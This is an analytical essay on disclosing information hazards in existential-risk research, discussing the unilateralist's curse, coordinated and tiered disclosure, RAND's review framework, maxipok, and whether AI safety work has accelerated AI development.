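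*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists other people who did good by defying those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back, so a rule of conformity would only slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that if other pressures make people too timid, the curse could move them closer to the right amount of boldness. They also suspect that people are more likely to remember the mavericks who succeeded than the ones who did damage.

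The best reply about Ellsberg seems to come from a commenter on the essay. The model assumes that everyone is judging the common good, but many of the officials who stayed silent had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was weak evidence about whether a leak would benefit the public. A researcher should likewise discount the silence of colleagues who would lose money or reputation if a danger became known.

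The essay makes an exception for subjects like weapons technology, but claims that people already understand the harms there and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor. That is hard to accept after the bird flu dispute, in which well-meaning experts disagreed about how harmful the papers were.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse calls for extra caution where nothing later would catch a mistake. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on even if it might have side effects, because later trials can catch them. Society also often tolerates individual errors or even makes use of them, as markets do with overconfident entrepreneurs. Armstrong names three areas that need more caution: rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated activities, and new technologies. Much existential-risk research concerns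 all three.

He also noticed that flu researchers defended their experiments with ordinary safety procedures, including reviews by colleagues who shared their priorities. Those procedures may work well for ordinary accidents, but nobody had designed them for a small chance of a pandemic.

### Whether waiting keeps the choice open

In the discussion of Turchin's essay, Gregory Lewis said that researchers have reason to be extra cautious because publication is irreversible, while a researcher who waits can still publish later.

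How much that choice is worth depends on what she could learn by waiting. Suppose a release has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 10 in 100,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Publishing now would lower the risk by 2 in 100,000 on average. If she could find out which case is true through a year of private study, she could publish only in the good case. That would lower the risk by 6 in 100,000 on average, before subtracting any benefit lost to the delay. She should wait unless the delay would eliminate more than two thirds of that reduction. If she would learn nothing during the year, waiting has no such advantage.

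Delaying a warning can also permanently weaken its effect. Another commenter imagined someone who foresaw computer hacking early enough to persuade the designers of the programming language C to make it safer. The same warning would have less effect once millions of programs depended on the unsafe version. The commenter thought this applied to dangers that grow as a technology spreads, and couldn't think of an example in biotechnology. Mirror bacteria may be one. If drug companies come to depend on the chemistry that leads towards a mirror organism, governments will find it much harder to set limits on that chemistry than they would today.

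A researcher who waits also relies on everyone else who knows the secret to keep it. If each of ten people has a 2% chance per year of letting it out, the chance that at least one does is 18% in the first year and 64% within five years. A leak would probably be worse than a planned release, because it would come without any advice on reducing the danger. A group that withholds information should therefore prepare a public explanation in advance and use the delay to work on a defence.

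### Releasing information in stages

In the game with two sites and one guard, telling only the defender halved the success rate of attacks compared with publishing. Lewis and colleagues generalise this into a rule that information should be disclosed in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. That usually means something between silence and full publication, but the intermediate options have different weaknesses.

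#### Deadlines

Computer security researchers often use coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately and agrees to keep quiet while it prepares a fix, but sets a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, after which it may publish even if the company has done nothing.

The deadline exists because a company might otherwise ignore a flaw its customers don't know about, and there is fairly good evidence that publicity speeds repairs. If the company misses the deadline, users can at least switch the product off.

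The same threat to publish would be reckless for a biological danger with no remedy. If a health ministry failed to reply within 90 days, publishing the details would mostly harm people who had no say in the matter. A deadline could still be useful if missing it had a milder consequence, such as the researcher going to another government or announcing that a problem exists without saying what it is. Misusers could still learn from such an announcement that there is something to look for.

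#### A widening circle

On a podcast, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch advised anyone with a potentially dangerous idea to share it gradually instead of writing a blog post about it right away. He suggested first asking three trusted people who reason well about human extinction to think about the consequences and whom to tell next. The group would then grow until it either knew the idea was harmless or had a plan for dealing with it.

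This method is attractive because the group can stop at any point. But Turchin, who said he always consulted people before publishing, found that friends were too kind. They once told him a text was harmless, but strangers reacted in the opposite way. He also found that few people could follow a complicated idea and that the best thinkers had no time to read it. A reviewer might also call an idea harmless because she believed, for mistaken reasons, that it was false.

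Consulting more people also increases the number who could release the information on their own, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Critch's procedure therefore works better if the first three people consulted include someone likely to disagree, and if everyone agrees to accept the group's decision before hearing the details. It also helps to start with people who couldn't carry out the idea and to describe it vaguely at first.

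#### Redaction, and the case of botulinum toxin H

Another option is to publish a finding without its most dangerous part, as the discoverers of botulinum toxin H did by withholding its genetic sequence. Other laboratories needed that sequence, either to develop an antitoxin if the toxin really resisted every existing treatment or to find the mistake if it didn't. When they eventually tested the bacterium, their results contradicted both the claim that the toxin resisted treatment and the claim that its sequence differed substantially from those of the seven known types. The correction appeared in 2016 in the same journal as the original papers.

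A commentary published with it accepted that scientists should look for possible misuse, but called it unethical to hold back rival researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure might have brought more benefit than risk in this case.

The case supports sharing with qualified laboratories more than it supports publishing everything. The researchers had protected the public from misuse by withholding the sequence, but they had no quick way to let a competitor check their work. The correction came from people who had samples of the bacterium, and they could have received both the samples and the sequence much earlier without anyone posting the sequence online.

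#### Verified access

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) recounts how researchers prepared a paper, published in *Science* in October 2025, on a weakness they had found in a biosecurity safeguard. They spent ten months working confidentially with organisations that could repair it, and delayed publication until the repairs were in wide use. They then consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to publish. Some of those consulted wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint.

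They settled on tiered access, in which the more hazardous material is harder to get. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, runs the system under these rules:

- Applicants give their identity, their affiliation and what they intend to do with the material.
- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request and approves only legitimate scientists doing relevant work.
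- The data and code fall into several tiers according to hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
- Approved users sign an agreement, including a promise not to disclose the material, before they receive anything.
- IBBIS can declassify material when the danger subsides, and another trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS closes.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running indefinitely. The company believes the journal was the first leading one to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

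These rules address several earlier failures. Competitors can check the work, which was difficult with toxin H, and there is already a way to pass the details to the right people, which nobody managed to arrange for the bird flu papers. The provision for declassification is also valuable, because secrets otherwise tend to outlast the reasons for keeping them. But each additional approved user might leak the material, and although a leak can be punished under a non-disclosure agreement, it can't be undone. The rules also favour people with an institutional affiliation.

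NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would extend the idea from research papers to AI tools for biology. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants access to depend on how risky a tool is. Downloading a published paper leaves no record of how it is used, but NTI argues that controlling access to AI tools also makes it possible to oversee their use.

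### RAND's procedure for deciding

Tiered access still requires somebody to decide which findings need it. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* describes US federal reviews as slow and opaque. They caught only a small fraction of the relevant research, according to the report, and covered only federally funded work. The report sets out a procedure that institutions can run themselves, which was tried out on RAND's own projects.

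First, before the institution approves a project, the lead researcher fills in a short form on whether the work might create a new information hazard or worsen a known one. If she answers yes or maybe, she describes the information, who might misuse it, how severe the harm could be and how she would reduce it. She also lists the benefits, including any unrelated to security that would be lost if the work were kept secret. The form usually takes less than half an hour, and a project with no apparent hazard passes quickly.

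If the institution approves the project, the team completes a second form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than halfway through. This form has 16 questions, and the team must estimate how likely misuse is and how well anyone could prevent or detect it. The team repeats both forms when the work ends, before publication, in case the results were more hazardous than expected.

To reach a recommendation, the team scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5. It averages the answers, adjusts the averages to fit a five-by-five grid, and looks up the project's risk group.

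| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research and publish it normally |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish it without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For example, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence is in the intermediate group. The institution's leaders then weigh the score against the written answers and the benefits. In difficult cases they can call in an independent review body that includes outside experts. This body may recommend full publication, redaction, restricted sharing or abandoning the work.

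The best part of this design is its timing. A team that has filled in the first form has at least considered what to publish before there is anything to leak. In the bird flu dispute, researchers asked that question after a conference talk had revealed the result.

The grid is much less suited to existential risk. The paper warns that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance, a hundredfold difference, can both fall into the lowest category for likelihood. Most extinction risks fall into that category and have enormous consequences. In the earlier invented example, the benefit of a report was 1 in 10,000 and its hazard 2 in 100,000. Both would get the lowest score, so the grid could not show which was larger. The paper recommends calculating expected harm directly in such cases, which brings back the difficulty of estimating small probabilities.

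The review is also less independent than its name suggests. The institution's leaders decide whether to convene the outside experts, and they can reject the experts' advice. These leaders might have to stop a project, but they usually want it to succeed. The process also starts with the researcher judging whether there is a hazard, so if the researcher makes an honest mistake, the experts may never see the project.

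Restricted sharing also has limits. One expert who advised on the framework said that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even if only people with a need to know are supposed to receive it.

### What secrecy costs

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy tends to serve insiders. People who run a secret programme can keep out critics who would expose its failures, and their superiors hear mostly from people whose careers depend on the programme. On this view, a committee that decides what the public may know will eventually use that power to protect itself.

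Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, unrepresentative group had built much of existential risk research around its own values. They wanted more democratic judgement about dangers that affect everyone. Their concern applies strongly to disclosure, because the decision is partly about values. In Clancy's calculation, whether to pause science depended mainly on how much the distant future is worth. Virologists can estimate how easily someone could misuse a paper, but they have no special authority on how much a possible cure today matters compared with people who might live in a million years.

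A public vote on whether to release a secret would reveal it, but the public can still decide the rules, such as who sits on a review board, how long secrecy may last and how a researcher can appeal. Several democracies oversee intelligence agencies this way, with a few elected representatives seeing secret material on the public's behalf. This safeguard is imperfect because the representatives depend on what the agencies tell them. An institution can also publish statistics on its decisions, or summaries that leave out identifying details, as RAND suggests. Critics could then see whether a board was blocking every embarrassing result.

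Insiders do not always gain from secrecy. Lewis and colleagues point out that universities seldom give permanent posts for papers that researchers withhold. Scientists usually have a career incentive to publish, while a company that makes a dangerous product may prefer silence. Neither should decide alone, and a board drawn from only one side would share that side's interests.

#### Researchers with nobody to ask

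Most of these safeguards assume that the researcher has a review board or at least knows the right people, but someone working alone may have neither. One commenter on Turchin's essay said he had had little luck contacting people about his ideas, and expected most new ideas to come from outside the established group. Turchin complained that of the three people who could follow his reasoning on one problem, one was dead, one did not answer emails and the third had a flawed theory of his own.

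Telling such a person to reach a consensus before publishing doesn't help much. If nobody replies, she may post the idea on a forum to find a reader who understands it, and people who might misuse it can read it there too. Turchin suggested a standing committee that would read every submission promptly and take responsibility for saying whether to publish it. Its contact details would be public, though perhaps not the names of all its members.

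The committee would need to keep its records from becoming a catalogue of dangerous ideas for someone to steal. It could ask for a vague description first, request details only when necessary, and delete what it no longer needs. It would also have to offer researchers something in return, since they get little credit for staying silent. A researcher could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a sealed report, a short code that lets anyone check later that she has not altered it. That would protect her claim to have had the idea first, but it wouldn't show whether the idea was correct.

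#### Checking a claim without its evidence

Secrecy also weakens warnings. It weakened Turchin's claim about biological risks, which he said could require hazardous information to prove. Outsiders who can't see the proof can't tell a careful researcher from a mistaken one, or from one who wants funding.

Independent reviewers can examine the evidence privately and publish only their verdict. This works best if at least one reviewer was sceptical at first and has nothing to gain from the claim being true. Readers still have to trust the reviewers, so the verdict deserves less confidence than an open result that hundreds of scientists have tried to refute. But a funder can reasonably ask who outside the project has seen the evidence and whether that person was free to disagree. If nobody outside has seen it, the funder can pay for a private review before funding anything else.

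## Whether risk research is useless without information benefits

Turchin gave no argument for his claim that research on existential risk is useless unless its info-benefits exceed its info-hazards. He simply called it obvious. An argument for it might go like this:

- Researchers study existential risks in order to lower them.
- Research can lower a risk only by producing information that people act on.
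- Spreading that information also creates hazards.
- So unless the benefits exceed the hazards, the research fails in its aim and is useless.

The claim about uselessness is harder to defend than his milder next sentence, in which he asked only that people weigh the benefits of information against its hazards. Even Lewis, who rejected much of Turchin's practical advice, agreed that people should disclose hazardous information only when the benefits outweigh the downsides.

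### Whether research works only through information

A project can change the risk even if nobody uses its findings, for example by training people. An epidemiologist who has spent ten years on a disease that never spread can switch to one that does. Turchin could fairly reply that skill is a kind of information, but someone estimating the info-benefit of a single paper would probably leave skill out.

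These side effects can also raise the risk. For example, Alton's *The end is nigh* says that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding, partly by introducing its founders to their first funder. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with influencing the early AI investments of Thiel, a technology investor, and with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders. A list of the hazards in Yudkowsky's published work would miss the introduction to a funder, because it was not a research finding.

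Turchin surely exaggerated when he remarked that people who study existential risks are the most dangerous people in the world because they know how to destroy it. Knowing that something could kill everyone is far from being able to do it. But defensive research can give a dangerous person skills and materials. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, no rule about publication would have prevented the attack.

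The step about hazards also has exceptions. A catalogue of asteroids gives almost nobody a new way to do harm, and a volcano can't adapt to a new defence. For dangers like these, research meets his condition if it has any info-benefit at all.

### Waste and harm

Research with no info-benefit and no hazard is a waste of effort, but research with more hazard than benefit is harmful because it makes a catastrophe more likely. The invented figures below are changes in risk per 100,000 if the researcher publishes.

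| Research | Info-benefit | Info-hazard | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report on a familiar danger that changes nobody's plans | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new way to cause harm, with no possible defence | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| A weakness that defenders could fix, given time | 5 | 8 | −3 |

The research on the weakness has the worst score in the table, but it is the only project that could help anyone. If telling only the defenders kept four fifths of the benefit and a tenth of the hazard, its score would be 3.2. A funder who cancelled all three projects as useless would lose that value.

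Lewis tries to have a clear objective before he gathers hazardous information, and he distrusts vague justifications such as improving background knowledge. His rule would not necessarily rule out the work on the weakness, but it would probably rule out the research on the new way to cause harm, since nobody could say whom that research was supposed to help.

Passing Turchin's test doesn't make research a good use of money either. If a project with a net value of 1 takes the only qualified specialist away from one worth 10, the world is worse off by 9.

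### Research that stays private

Turchin's step from open discussion to research works only if open discussion is the one way to use a result.

Lewis mentions red-teaming, in which specialists look for ways to get past an organisation's defences. Professionals usually do it to inform a particular decision, and they seldom publish what they find. For example, a bank that hires people to break into its vault learns where it needs a new lock, but it would be foolish to publish their report.

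So the value of a result is the value of its best available use, minus the expected harm from leaks and the cost of the work. If a researcher could keep every harmful result secret with no chance of a leak, her research could at worst waste money. She would be much like the lone decision-maker in Good's theorem, who can always act as if she had learned nothing.

Turchin would probably answer that private research works badly because groups with separate secrets cannot compare risks or check one another's work. He complained that someone had once advised him not to repost a published study because the attention might be dangerous, and he thought such reluctance left people with a poorer understanding of the risks. These are good reasons to expect less from private research, but a health ministry that learns in confidence that its vaccine stock is flawed can still replace the vaccine without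 knowing anything about other risks, such as asteroids.

### Single results and the whole field

Turchin's condition could apply to each result or to the field as a whole, and the answers can differ. Suppose that publishing half of all results would lower the risk by 3 in 100,000 each, and publishing the other half would raise it by 5 in 100,000 each. A field that published everything would do harm, raising the risk by an average of 1 in 100,000 per result. If researchers could tell the two kinds apart and published only the helpful ones, the field would lower the risk by an average of 1.5 in 100,000 per result, counting the withheld results as zero.

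Nobody sorts perfectly. If researchers misjudge a share *e* of each kind, the average value per result is:

½ × (1 − *e*) × 3 − ½ × *e* × 5 = 1.5 − 4*e*

With a 20% error rate, the field is still worth +0.7 per result. That value falls to zero at an error rate of 37.5%, and above that rate researchers would do better to publish nothing.

Publishing a bad result does more harm than withholding a good one, so strict review can be better. Suppose a reviewer wrongly withholds 40% of the good results but wrongly publishes only 5% of the bad ones. The field is then worth almost 0.8 per result, slightly more than if the reviewer misjudged 20% of each, even though this reviewer makes more mistakes in total.

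A field can therefore be worth having even if full openness would make it harmful. This seems to me the most serious problem with reading Turchin's claim as a judgment about whether research is worthwhile.

#### Leaks

The calculation assumed that withheld results stay secret. With 20% sorting errors, half of all results are withheld, and four fifths of those are harmful. The damage from a leak depends on who gets the information. In the table, "everyone" means that a leak has the same effect as publication. For leaks that reach only misusers, I assume that a good result has a benefit of 4 and a hazard of 1, and a bad result has a benefit of 2 and a hazard of 7.

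| Share of withheld results that leak | Leaks reach everyone | Leaks reach only misusers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 20% | +0.36 | +0.12 |
| 40% | +0.02 | −0.46 |
| 100% | −1 | −2.2 |

If everything leaks to everyone, sorting the results achieves nothing and the field's net value returns to −1. Theft is worse, because misusers get the information and defenders don't. If more than about 24% of the withheld results are stolen, doing the research is worse than not doing it.

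The share that leaks may also depend on how far ahead the researchers are. Bostrom suggests that in military research, a bigger technological lead might make secrets leak faster, and that a country may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret from its enemies. Faster research would then give both sides more destructive weapons without changing the lead. He thought that a country with overwhelmingly superior conventional forces might be unwise to rush to invent the fission bomb. Someone who studies future catastrophes could be in a similar position, since misusers have the most reason to steal the results furthest beyond what they already know.

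One of the responses Bostrom lists is to invest less in discovering certain kinds of information. A funder can sort proposals before there are any results to steal, but will probably make more mistakes, because nobody yet knows what the research will find. With a 30% error rate, sorting proposals is worth +0.3 each. That is worse than sorting finished results with 20% errors if nothing leaks, but better if more than about 24% of the withheld results leak to everyone. (A rejected proposal can leak too, though it usually contains much less.)

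### Whether survival is the only measure

So far we have considered only the probability of catastrophe. People also do research for other reasons, and some of those reasons would still hold even if the research reduced no risk.

Knowledge may be worth having for its own sake. People wanted to know what killed the dinosaurs, and the answer would have been interesting even if nobody could ever deflect an asteroid. Turchin could accept that such work is useful palaeontology and still call it useless for reducing risk. Curiosity is also a weak justification for creating a real hazard. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

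Ordinary benefits are harder to dismiss. Suppose a risky experiment leads to a flu vaccine that saves 10,000 lives a year for 20 years, but also raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. It saves 200,000 lives and causes 80,000 expected deaths, so it looks worthwhile to anyone who counts only people alive today. Anyone who counts future people equally will reject it if extinction would prevent more than 12 billion future lives, which is about 90 years of births at the present rate. Maxipok rejects it in either case because it gives no weight to the lives the vaccine saves.

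Turchin wrote that people *could* treat the change in the probability of extinction as the only important measure, citing Bostrom's maxipok, but he did not insist on it. He would probably defend it by saying that the other benefits are small compared with the loss of the whole future. That argument is persuasive when the other benefit is satisfying idle curiosity, but much less so when it is saving 200,000 lives, unless one already accepts his view of how much the future matters.

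#### The case against maxipok

Maxipok is also disputed among people who care mainly about the distant future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, divides the effect of an action into two parts:

ΔV = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is how good the future would be on average if humanity avoids one. The subscript 1 means taking the action, and 0 means not taking it. The left-hand part is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand part, which maxipok leaves out, is the gain from making the surviving world better.

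In the paper's example, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce diversity, making the future 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100 points, the government adds about 1 point by preventing extinction and subtracts 5 by making the future worse. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government, although that would be the right choice only if the damage were less than 1%.

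The same could happen with a disclosure. If a report on bioterrorism persuaded governments to set up that state, the report would have an enormous info-benefit, a full percentage point, but would still make the world worse. A study of how to keep a future world government accountable might do a great deal of good despite having no info-benefit.

Bostrom's defence of maxipok, as the paper reconstructs it, depends on futures being either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between. If so, almost all that anyone can usefully do is make a very good future more likely. One reason to expect this split is that any decent civilisation might eventually work out what is best and do it. The paper objects that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide up the resources of space, some using them well and others badly, so that the total value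 falls somewhere in the middle. The paper concludes that reducing existential risk is still important, but that people should also try to influence which values and institutions become permanent.

A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper posted on a forum, objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb and cannot be false, so the question is whether people would do better with another rule. The reader also suspected that most ways of making bad institutions permanent would leave a future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. Another reader thought maxipok was easier to agree on, because America, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but are unlikely to agree on whose values to make permanent.

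Turchin could use these replies, and I think they work for most of the information he had in mind. A finding about volcanic winters affects how many people survive but has little influence on who governs them. The measure is much less reliable for research on risks whose obvious remedy is surveillance or concentrated power. It also depends on survival being good. Some people doubt that it is because they think the future could contain more suffering than happiness, so for them what Turchin called a benefit might be a harm.

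### Whether risk research lowers risk on balance

Bostrom offered no evidence for his presumption that studying existential risks tends to reduce them, but there is some reason to believe it. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and the people trying to protect it have more money and laboratories than the few who might want to destroy it. However, most people who believe the research helps are the ones doing it, which may bias them.

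Humanity's survival so far can't settle whether risk research works. Suppose the research halves the risk of extinction, from 0.2% a year to 0.1%. The chance of surviving 50 years then rises from about 90% to 95%. If someone starts out thinking the research is equally likely to work this well or not at all, 50 years of survival should raise their confidence that it works from 50% to only about 51%.

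For a similar reason, a long record of harmless publications is weaker evidence that a field is safe than it seems. If a field produced 999 results that each lowered the risk by 3 units and one that raised it by 5,000, it would raise the risk overall, but an auditor who examined 100 results at random would have a 90% chance of missing the harmful one.

Looking for evidence about the steps in between would be more practical. Someone could choose a hundred findings at random, to avoid picking only famous ones, and trace over ten years whether any official, engineer or laboratory acted differently because of them. If almost none had any effect, the field would be wasting its effort. Evidence of harm is harder to collect, because terrorists don't announce their plans the way governments announce new safety programmes. Court records and captured documents would help, but they come mostly from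 people who were caught.

Pauses in research offer another test of its benefits. The American government stopped funding some virus research between 2014 and 2017, and a careful comparison with similar research that continued would give some idea of what the paused work had been contributing to disease surveillance and vaccine work. Forecasters could also estimate a paper's effects before an editor decides whether to print it, including effects that someone can check within a few years, such as how many laboratories change their procedures.

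#### AI as a test case

AI is probably the most worrying case for Bostrom's presumption. According to *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, AI safety work contributed to some degree to the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The list also mentions that such work could speed up AI through technical advances, trained staff, funding and publicity. People have raised this worry about training models on human ratings of their answers, which safety researchers helped to develop, and now raise it about research into how models work internally. The list does not conclude that AI safety work has done more harm than good so far.

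*What just happened?* makes the harsher claim that a practical style of alignment research helped the three leading companies push hard towards artificial general intelligence in the name of safety. On this account, the distinction between making AI safer and making it more capable lost most of its meaning. If so, even honest experts would find it difficult to sort results into good and bad, because the same result is often both.

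Neither piece shows what would have happened otherwise. The early start may have been worth it if people starting such companies later would have cared less about safety. Anyone who blames safety research for the companies should also credit it with the people who now study their systems and campaign for limits on them.

One could check part of this by comparing companies with roots in safety research to their rivals, looking at whether they delay risky products more often or let outsiders test them earlier. Even a clear difference would not show whether the extra caution made up for the lost time.

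A commenter on Turchin's essay doubted that hindsight always helps with such questions. More than eighty years after the first reactor, nobody can say whether the discovery of nuclear chain reactions has made humanity safer. It gave people electricity that would otherwise have come largely from fossil fuels, and the means to destroy civilisation. The commenter suggested that if nuclear war never comes, the danger may turn out to have encouraged countries to cooperate.
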